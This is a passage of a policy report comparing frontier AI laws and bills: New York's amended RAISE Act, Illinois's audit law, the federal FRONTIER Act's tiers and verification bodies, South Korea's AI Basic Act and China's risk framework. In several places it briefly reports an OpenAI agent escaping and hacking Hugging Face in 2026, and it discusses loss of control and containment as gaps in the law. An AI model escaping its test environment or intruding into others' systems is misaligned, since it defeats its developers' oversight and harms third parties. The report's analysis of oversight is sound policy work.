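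The Act also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. This clause mainly stopped big developers from claiming that their smaller models were exempt. It would have done little about small companies with powerful models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have produced a frontier model but had no duties under the Act, because it would have needed to train 17 such models to pass the $100 million threshold for large developers.

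The 2025 text was much stricter than SB 53 for the developers it covered. It prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce this. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Act did not define how much risk was unreasonable, so courts would have had to decide.

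Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue threshold and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. They also removed the distillation clause and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Like California, New York now has a lower tier and imposes civil penalties only on large developers, according to Davis Polk.

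New York also adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York's 2025 text had included the escape of a model's weights, the failure of important controls, and a model acting without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. That earlier definition could well have covered the break-ins of 2026, so the amendment removed a useful source of early warnings.

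The New York Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years, and share the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York can strengthen the law without another vote.

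### Illinois adds an audit

The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, Levi and colleagues report. Like the amended New York law, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, although some duties start a year later. It uses California's two tiers, with the same compute and revenue thresholds.

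| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership statement and fees for large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for failing in the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

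The audit requirement is the important difference between the Illinois and California laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists whistleblower protection as an area where Illinois goes further, because large developers must offer an anonymous channel and send monthly updates, but California's SB 53 contains both duties.

A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. California later dropped the requirement. In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

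The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer's auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read those documents on its premises. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

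Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act's section on frameworks, which include following its own framework. If the framework sets a low standard and the company meets it, the auditor can find full compliance even though the model is dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* therefore goes too far in describing the law as enabling independent inspections of AI systems. The audit is still an improvement on the other two laws, because a company that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons can no longer skip the tests and rely on nobody finding out. Illinois will also let developers comply through a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires comparable audits.

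### The case for grading by revenue

Revenue does well on the practical questions that Bommasani and colleagues ask. A company knows in January what it earned in the previous year, so it can tell its tier before it starts training a model. Accountants already have rules for measuring revenue. Listed companies publish the figure, and a state can check a private company's accounts more easily than it can reconstruct a training run.

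A revenue test also avoids the weakness of SB 1047's cost condition, which would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. With a revenue test, a large company stays in the upper tier no matter how far its training costs fall.

New York and Illinois had another reason to choose this threshold: California already used it. A developer that sells in all three states can write one framework and determine its tier once. Bommasani and colleagues had encouraged states to harmonise their rules for this reason. It is a good argument for using the same threshold everywhere, but not for basing that threshold on revenue.

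The argument about sparing small firms is weaker than it sounds, because a company reaches even the lower tier only by starting a training run that costs about $170 million. Firms that are small in the ordinary sense therefore have no duties under these laws. The revenue threshold helps only companies that can afford such a run but have not yet earned much, and writing a safety plan is a minor cost for them.

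A better defence is that a company with little revenue probably has few customers, so its model offers fewer opportunities for misuse. This is often true of a company that sells access to its model, but one that publishes the weights for free can have millions of users and almost no income. The defence also doesn't apply to the danger that someone steals the weights or that the model escapes during testing, since either can happen before the company has any customers.

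Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that size and cost do not measure risk, applies even more strongly to revenue, since training cost is at least related to the model. He may have accepted the revenue test because SB 53 demands less, so the tiers' obligations differ less and putting a company in the wrong tier does less damage. SB 1047 would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee developers, while SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a plan and follow it.

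### A rich company with little revenue

An imaginary company has raised $3 billion from investors and earned $40 million in 2026. In 2027 it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. On the same assumptions as before, the training takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs roughly $340 million. With 50,000 chips, the run lasts a little over three months. The company releases the model in September 2027.

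SB 1047 would have covered this model because its training cost far more than $100 million. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act would also have covered it, requiring the company to have a safety protocol before release and prohibiting release if the risk was unreasonable.

Under the three states' actual laws, the company is only in the lower tier. It must publish basic facts about its model and report any critical safety incident, but it does not need to have a framework or publish any assessment of whether the model could cause a catastrophe.

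Suppose the model sells well, and revenue reaches $400 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028. The tier depends on the previous calendar year's revenue, so the company stays in the lower tier throughout 2028, even though it passes $500 million that spring. It becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029, about 16 months after releasing the model. The Illinois duty to hire an auditor begins 90 days later, in April. By then the company may well have released a more capable successor.

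If a big technology company controlled the developer, the same model would be in the upper tier from the start, because the law adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. But an investor that does not control the developer is not an affiliate, however much it has invested.

Lawmakers could close this gap by putting a company in the upper tier if it either has more than $500 million in revenue or has spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to use yearly spending on AI research or compute would have a similar effect. Spending is somewhat harder to check than revenue because a company that owns its chips has to estimate the cost of a training run. New York's 2025 text dealt with this by using average cloud prices. The change would add few companies to the upper tier, and all of them could afford the extra work. It would not help with a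 dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because the developer may have no duties under any of the three laws, whatever it earns or spends.

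## What would the three tiers of the federal FRONTIER Act require?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It would sort developers into three tiers, one more than the state laws have, based on their spending on AI as well as their revenue. Outsiders would judge whether the precautions of top-tier developers were good enough, which no state requires. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules.

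### Tests and duties

The table follows the text of the *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The dollar figures are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
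| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance; register; report on risks from models used inside the company |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Undergo continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) |

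AI spending includes development, training, security and evaluation, so a company cannot leave out its failed experiments. A company's tier can change on the first day of any month, so it can change sooner than under the state laws. The imaginary start-up in the last section would become a large developer under the FRONTIER Act by January 2028 if it had spent $1 billion on AI by then, but not until January 2029 under the state laws.

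The transparency report resembles California's, but would also include any assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer made under its framework. Developers in the lowest tier do not need a framework, so many would have no assessment to include. A developer that never released its model would not have to publish a report.

The bill's rules on reporting incidents are stricter than the states'. A developer would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The escape of an OpenAI agent in the summer of 2026 would probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the term. Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day would apply to all three tiers, whereas the states mostly exempt smaller developers.

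The middle tier is close to the Illinois law. An important addition is that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass its audit by promising very little. A large developer would also need a current registration, including the names of its main owners, before it could develop or operate a frontier model. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a properly completed filing, so the registration is not a licence.

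### What an IVO does

An IVO is a private organisation with a federal licence to assess the largest developers. To get the licence, it must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate.

An IVO, unlike an auditor under the Illinois law, would judge whether a developer's framework and overall precautions were adequate. It would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and its work would cover models the developer used only in-house.

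The IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion of that response. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to submit a supplemental report within seven days.

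The developer chooses its IVO, which gives the IVO the same incentive to be lenient as in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft. The bill's main remedy is that an IVO can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to fall short of the standard, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few organisations would take the work if one mistake could cost them billions. But this is close to complete immunity, so the system would depend on an Under Secretary willing to revoke licences.

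It also depends on there being enough IVOs. Very large developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity was licensed. The licensing rules could take 180 days, so even if an IVO were licensed the day they came out, assessments might not start until about 18 months after the bill became law.

### Benefits against catastrophic risk

The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. One natural reading is that a model passes if

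B > p × H,

where B is its expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and H is the harm the catastrophe would do.

Suppose a model has an expected benefit of $50 billion and a 1 percent chance of helping to cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected harm is

0.01 × 100,000 × $10 million = $10 billion,

and the model passes comfortably. Many people would be horrified by this result. The aviation rules described earlier limit the chance of a disaster however useful the aircraft is, but this standard has no such ceiling.

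The standard can also excuse a developer from taking cheap precautions. In this example, a $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, so the developer should adopt it. But the standard wouldn't require it, because the model already passes without it. A better standard would also require any further safeguard worth its cost.

Like other risk thresholds, the standard depends on probabilities that nobody can yet estimate reliably. If the IVO put the chance of disaster at 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected harm would be $100 billion and the same model would fail the standard.

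The bill also leaves unclear what happens to a model that fails. The developer must answer the IVO's recommendations in writing, but the bill does not expressly require it to carry them out. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but it is unclear whether these would bind developers or only IVOs. Without a rule requiring it to take corrective action, a developer could publish an unfavorable report and keep selling the model, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

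### From a referral to an emergency order

If an IVO finds that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

For example, suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. Officials must normally have given the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but they can skip this step if the danger is too close. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer makes the request on 11 March, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the Secretary has issued a final order, which requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic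 risk. A final order issued on 15 April would last until 14 July, and each renewal would need a new finding.

The developer could challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but would generally have to obey the provisional order until then. Each violation could cost $10 million per day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The order could not recall weights the developer had already published.

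The Secretary can issue an order against a frontier developer in any tier without a referral. But only very large developers have IVOs, so officials are less likely to get a warning about other developers.

These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If that risk was the reason for withdrawing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, the Act would have barred the administration from using export controls to do it and required it to offer a hearing and publish any final order. An administration could still avoid this procedure by giving a different reason, such as ordinary espionage.

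### Three companies under the joint test

Three hypothetical companies have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Tern earns about $600 million a year, mostly from older software. Birchfield runs a popular chatbot. Harrow is a research company that has raised a large sum from investors and sells almost nothing.

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
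|---|---|---|---|
| Tern | $1.8 billion | $800 million | Frontier developer |
| Birchfield | $25 billion | $11 billion | Very large frontier developer |
| Harrow | $30 million | $20 billion | Frontier developer |

Harrow has spent nearly twice as much on AI as Birchfield, but it is in the lowest tier with Tern because a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up. Harrow does not need a framework, audit or IVO. If it uses its best model only in-house, it does not have to publish anything about the model or send the government the regular reports on internal use that large developers must file. It must report a critical safety incident, and members of the public can report one too, but officials might otherwise learn nothing about the model.

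If Harrow started selling its model, it would become a large developer on the first day of the month after its 36-month revenue passed $50 million. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, assuming the Act had been in force for a year. It would not need an IVO until its revenue passed $5 billion, however much it spent.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its summary of the bill, describes the higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures". That would be a better test than the one in the bill. Without the revenue conditions, Harrow would be in the top tier and the other two companies would stay where they are.

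A smaller problem is that the bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a direct parent company, so a large technology company that owned Harrow outright might not have to count its own revenue towards Harrow's tier. This is probably a drafting error.

### What changed from the June draft

The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The 269-page draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An approving forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that the sponsors turned the draft's frontier provisions into a bill in seven weeks.

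The draft already provided for IVOs, but it separated large developers from the rest with a single threshold of $500 million in revenue, the figure the states use. The new test is stricter for some companies and looser for others. It covers a company the draft would have treated as small, one that has earned $60 million over three years and spent $1 billion on AI. But it puts Tern in the lowest tier, although Tern's revenue is above the draft's threshold.

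According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited every six months. The July bill still requires assessments every six months, but only for very large developers.

### Should federal law replace state law?

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has been the most contentious part of both texts. The June draft would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would have overridden a California law that makes companies disclose summaries of their training data. Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Representative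 Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, also objected, calling federal preemption a "non-starter".

The July bill preempts fewer kinds of law but has no expiry date. States could no longer impose their own transparency, outside audit or incident reporting duties on AI developers in connection with catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still protect children, enforce general consumer and civil rights laws, and regulate how businesses use AI. The training-data law would probably survive, as would California's whistleblower protections, which have no equivalent in the bill. State attorneys general could request federal reports and sue under the federal law.

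The sponsors want to prevent a patchwork of state rules, and many companies agree. Because there are only three state laws so far, all close to California's, the argument is more persuasive as a warning that dozens of future laws might conflict.

The drawback is that some companies would have fewer duties than they do now. As a large developer in California, Tern must publish a framework and follow it. If the FRONTIER Act passed, that duty would end and no federal duty would replace it.

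The bill could also leave developers with no duty to follow a framework under either state or federal law for up to a year. Preemption would presumably begin when the president signed the bill, since the bill sets no later date, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. A company could argue that the bill preempts only "new" obligations, not existing state duties, but this reading is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' stated targets. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

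### Arguments about the rest of the bill

Obernolte argues that the bill focuses oversight on the largest risks and gives developers clear rules. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These are good reasons to have tiers, but they only weakly support a test that puts Harrow in the lowest tier.

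Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill partly addresses this complaint by letting the Secretary stop a model, but it does not require developers to prove a model is safe before releasing it.

Within weeks, one cosponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, asked for changes. After the OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, Representative Subramanyam called for language on containing AI models and for a committee vote on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill requires frameworks to explain how a developer protects its weights from theft and responds to incidents, but not how it keeps a model inside a test environment. The Under Secretary could perhaps require this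 by regulation, but a clause in the Act would be more reliable, and the summer's break-ins are good evidence that it is needed.

### The bill's status in December 2026

H.R. 9925 has not become law. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A later report, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), attributes the delay to disputes over which committees should take the lead.

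Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, which no longer preempts stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. Republicans may find the bill harder to support without preemption, since uniform national rules were part of Obernolte's case for it.

The revision also competes with two new proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

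The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. To revive H.R. 9925, its supporters would have to reintroduce it under a new number and restart the committee process. Democrats will control both chambers by then, so a new version is more likely to resemble Trahan's revision than the July text, though it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

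## How do laws and drafts in other countries grade models?

South Korea has a national law for frontier models in force, while the US Congress has not agreed on one. The Korean AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and places safety duties on developers whose systems exceed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. China sorts AI risks into five levels, but so far only in guidance. Brazil and the United Kingdom have moved more slowly.

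### South Korea's class of large-scale AI

Article 32 of the Korean Act covers any AI system whose total training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The developer must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Under the decree, which Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) summarises, a system belongs to this class only if it meets three conditions:

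- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it uses cutting-edge AI technology;
- it is likely to have widespread and significant effects on people, such as on their fundamental rights.

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets its threshold at a total of 10^26 operations, though some accounts, including the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describe it as 10^26 operations per second.

Because a system must meet all three conditions, the class can shrink without anyone revising the decree. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2029 may be far behind the best models, and its developer could argue that it no longer uses cutting-edge technology. In the EU, a developer in this position has to persuade the Commission to drop a presumption. The Korean Act has a procedure for asking the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, a separate class, but Article 32 has no equivalent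 for large-scale AI. The class also excludes a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and Article 32 gives officials no power to add it.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the Act took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions. This is a little surprising, because *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) cites Epoch AI estimates of 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Either officials did not accept these figures, which Park calls speculative, or they thought the models failed one of the other two conditions. No Korean model had reached 10^26 operations, so the first developers with duties under Article 32 will probably be American.

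The Act therefore depends on reaching companies abroad. A foreign company must appoint a representative in South Korea if, in the previous year, it had revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million), earned at least 10 billion won from AI, or averaged a million daily Korean users over the last three months. The representative's duties include helping to submit the results that Article 32 requires.

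Enforcement is light. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and Jie reports that it can fine the company only if the company ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. On the assumptions used earlier for licensing, a training run of 10^26 operations costs more than eight thousand times as much. Park notes that the ministry can also issue suspension orders, which a company with many Korean customers would have more reason to fear. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. The first fines are therefore unlikely before 2027.

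Article 32 also does not require developers to let officials test a model before release. South Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, none of them before release, according to Money Today (2026). The ministry's safety guidelines, described in Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* (2026), cover reporting incidents to outsiders and submitting results, but the results come from the developer's own assessment.

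### The separate class of high-impact uses

Articles 33 to 35 of the Act cover "high-impact AI", a category based on what a system is used for. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the definition lists areas such as energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, loans, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren. A system in one of these areas is high-impact if it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

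The Korean Act requires companies that provide high-impact AI to plan how to manage its risks, explain its results, protect users and keep a human in charge, and to document all of this. Unlike the EU's Act, it does not ban any uses.

A system can belong to both classes. Suppose a software company builds a fully automated hiring service on a model that meets the three conditions for large-scale AI. The model's developer has the Article 32 duties because of how it trained the model and what the model can do. The hiring service is probably high-impact as well, because it decides who gets a job. Park criticises the ministry's guidelines on this second class because they treat the employer as the "user" whom the software company must protect, although the job applicant has more to lose. (Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, led the drafting of one proposal to amend the Act.)

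The government said in January that no domestic service was high-impact yet, because it applies the term only to fully automated systems, so by its count both classes were empty when the law took effect. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that civil society groups had already complained in November 2025 that the regulation was "virtually non-existent", while companies said that regulation would make them less competitive.

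An empty class is defensible if the law is meant for future models. It saves the ministry from writing rules in a hurry after a dangerous model appears. But it works only if officials recognise the first model that qualifies, and two of the three conditions require judgement.

### A European structure with an American number

The Korean Act combines the two patterns described in earlier sections. Park writes that South Korea modelled it on the EU's AI Act, with less strict rules, partly because the science ministry wanted to legislate quickly and partly to satisfy activist groups that preferred the European approach. Like the EU's law, it has one set of rules for uses and another for advanced models. Article 32 drew partly on California's SB 1047.

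South Korea's proposed threshold of 10^26 follows the American one. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the ministry chose the figure with overseas trends in mind and gives the "U.S." standard as its example. It mentions the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 but does not adopt it. CSIS notes that American texts took 10^26 from Biden's executive order. Trump revoked that order the day before South Korea promulgated its Act, but California had put the same figure into SB 53 by the time the ministry published its draft decree.

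The two influences conflict. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered dozens of models on the first day. The higher threshold covers no Korean developer for now, which fits the ministry's stated aim of promoting the industry.

The government can change the compute threshold without a vote in the National Assembly, because the Act leaves it to the decree. It revised the decree in July 2026, less than six months after the Act took effect. The changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) cover matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups, not the threshold, but the revision shows how quickly the government could act. Ministerial notices and guidelines rank below the decree. The guidelines do not bind companies, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

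On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed a second way into the class, which would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. They argue that the Act contains only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for dangerous models (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Their argument overlooks Article 32, but the proposal would fix a weakness in that article by letting officials designate dangerous models below 10^26 operations. The European Commission already has a similar power.

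The proposal is one of nine amendments that legislators introduced in about six weeks. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the national AI strategy committee decided in November that the government should generally amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. Any new Korean tier is therefore more likely to come through an amendment than a separate frontier law.

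### China's five levels of risk

Chinese regulators often use "classification and grading", which means sorting things by type and then ranking them by importance or potential harm. For example, China's cybersecurity rules sort computer systems into five grades, and its Data Security Law of 2021 gives stronger protection to more important data. It was natural to try the same method on AI.

China's binding AI rules mostly target particular services. Park lists regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of synthetic content. Developers of large models must also file records with the authorities before offering products, according to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*. This requirement is heavier than any in Article 32 of the Korean Act, which lets a developer release a model without asking for permission.

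China grades AI risk in a separate document that does not have the force of law. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), in September 2024. It sorted risks by type, such as flaws in the technology and harms from its use. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) points out that, unlike the EU's rules on uses, it did not rank them by severity.

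The second version, from September 2025, added the ranking. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it has five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Three things determine the level:

- the application scenario, meaning what people use the AI for;
- its level of intelligence;
- the scale on which people use it.

Of these factors, only the level of intelligence concerns how advanced a model is. Suppose one company uses a very capable model to write dialogue for a small video game, and another uses the same model to manage a city's electricity supply. The level of intelligence is the same, but the scenario and scale differ, so the second use should rank higher. The same model can therefore have different levels in different uses, whereas the EU's rules on general-purpose models give it a single level.

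This approach handles ordinary accidents well, because a mistake in a power grid matters more than a mistake in a game. It is less suited to theft or escape, because someone who stole the weights would have the same model whether they came from the game company or the electricity company.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's second version as a technical document that is "exploring risk grading methods", which suggests that the levels are still provisional. TC260 is also preparing a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications. The standard might give companies a definite procedure, but its title again refers to applications, not models.

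One proposal in the framework is closer to a compute threshold. According to LexisNexis, it would require developers to file records for AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain level, or that serve particular industries. This resembles Biden's reporting duty, except that a system could also qualify because of the industry it serves.

### The Chinese scholars' draft

A group of Chinese academics led by Zhang Linghan published a draft general AI law in March 2024. The draft has no official status, and Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

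*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists a draft Chinese AI law, probably this one, alongside Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act among the texts that explicitly tie extra scrutiny to training compute. So at least some Chinese legal scholars have considered the criterion that Western legislators use for foundation models. Their draft is not government policy, though. Belfield's statement that frontier AI regulation was "now government policy" in China refers to the rules on generative AI, which target a type of service.

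### Brazil, the United Kingdom and Australia

Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023 had passed the Senate and was before the Chamber of Deputies in early 2026. Park groups it with the EU and Korean Acts as a "horizontal" law, which applies one set of rules across many industries. The bill borrows the EU's term "systemic risk" for a class of general-purpose AI. The class and its duties are not final, because the Chamber can still amend the bill, and the Senate would then have to consider the changes.

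The British government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models. Two months later, Belfield listed the United Kingdom among the places with a proposed frontier bill. But in 2026 Park still cited the 2023 white paper for the British approach. In that paper, the government said it would "not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies". Even a single class for the most powerful models would depart from that principle. The British licensing scheme described earlier comes from ControlAI, not the government.

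In November 2026, Australia also began moving towards a law that would require risk assessments and incident reports for advanced AI, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026). EU law and the American state laws already require both.

### What each scheme grades, and who may change it

The table compares the Korean and Chinese measures with the EU's classes of general-purpose model.

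| Scheme | Legal force | What it grades | Levels | Who may change them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Binding | Models, by capability, with compute as a presumption | Two | The Commission can change the threshold and designate models |
| South Korea, large-scale AI | Binding | Systems, by compute, technology and likely effects | One class above the threshold | The government, by decree |
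| South Korea, high-impact AI | Binding | Uses, by area and likely effects | One class | The National Assembly; the government can add areas by decree |
| China, second framework | Guidance | Risks, by scenario, intelligence and scale | Five | The standards committee |

The number of levels is a poor guide to how strict a scheme is. China's framework has the most levels, but companies are not legally required to follow it. South Korea's single class of large-scale AI carries legal duties, although perhaps for very few companies.

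All of these schemes let officials change at least part of the test without new legislation. South Korea's government has the most freedom over the compute threshold because the Act does not specify a number. It could lower the threshold to 10^25 operations if smaller models became dangerous, or keep raising it so that no Korean company ever reached it. Article 32 sets no minimum standard to prevent such increases.

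## How far did lawmakers draw on developers' own safety levels?

No law has adopted a company's safety levels as legal tiers. Several require the largest developers to write their own levels or thresholds, publish them and follow them. The companies therefore had more influence on what a safety policy should contain than on how the law classifies models.

### The companies' schemes

Anthropic published the first of the developers' schemes, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic called the safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a name it adapted from laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own schemes.

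| Company and policy | First version | How it grades models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | One ladder of safety levels, from ASL-1 upwards |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas; from April 2025, only "high" and "critical", in three areas |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | "Critical capability levels", set separately for each danger, such as cyberattacks |

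One of Anthropic's triggers for ASL-3 protections was a model's ability to give significant help with a biological weapon to someone with an undergraduate science degree. The protections included stronger defences against theft of the model's weights and filters to block dangerous answers about biology. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had this ability. Anthropic (2026) calls such promises "if-then" commitments because the company decides in advance what it will do if a model has a given ability.

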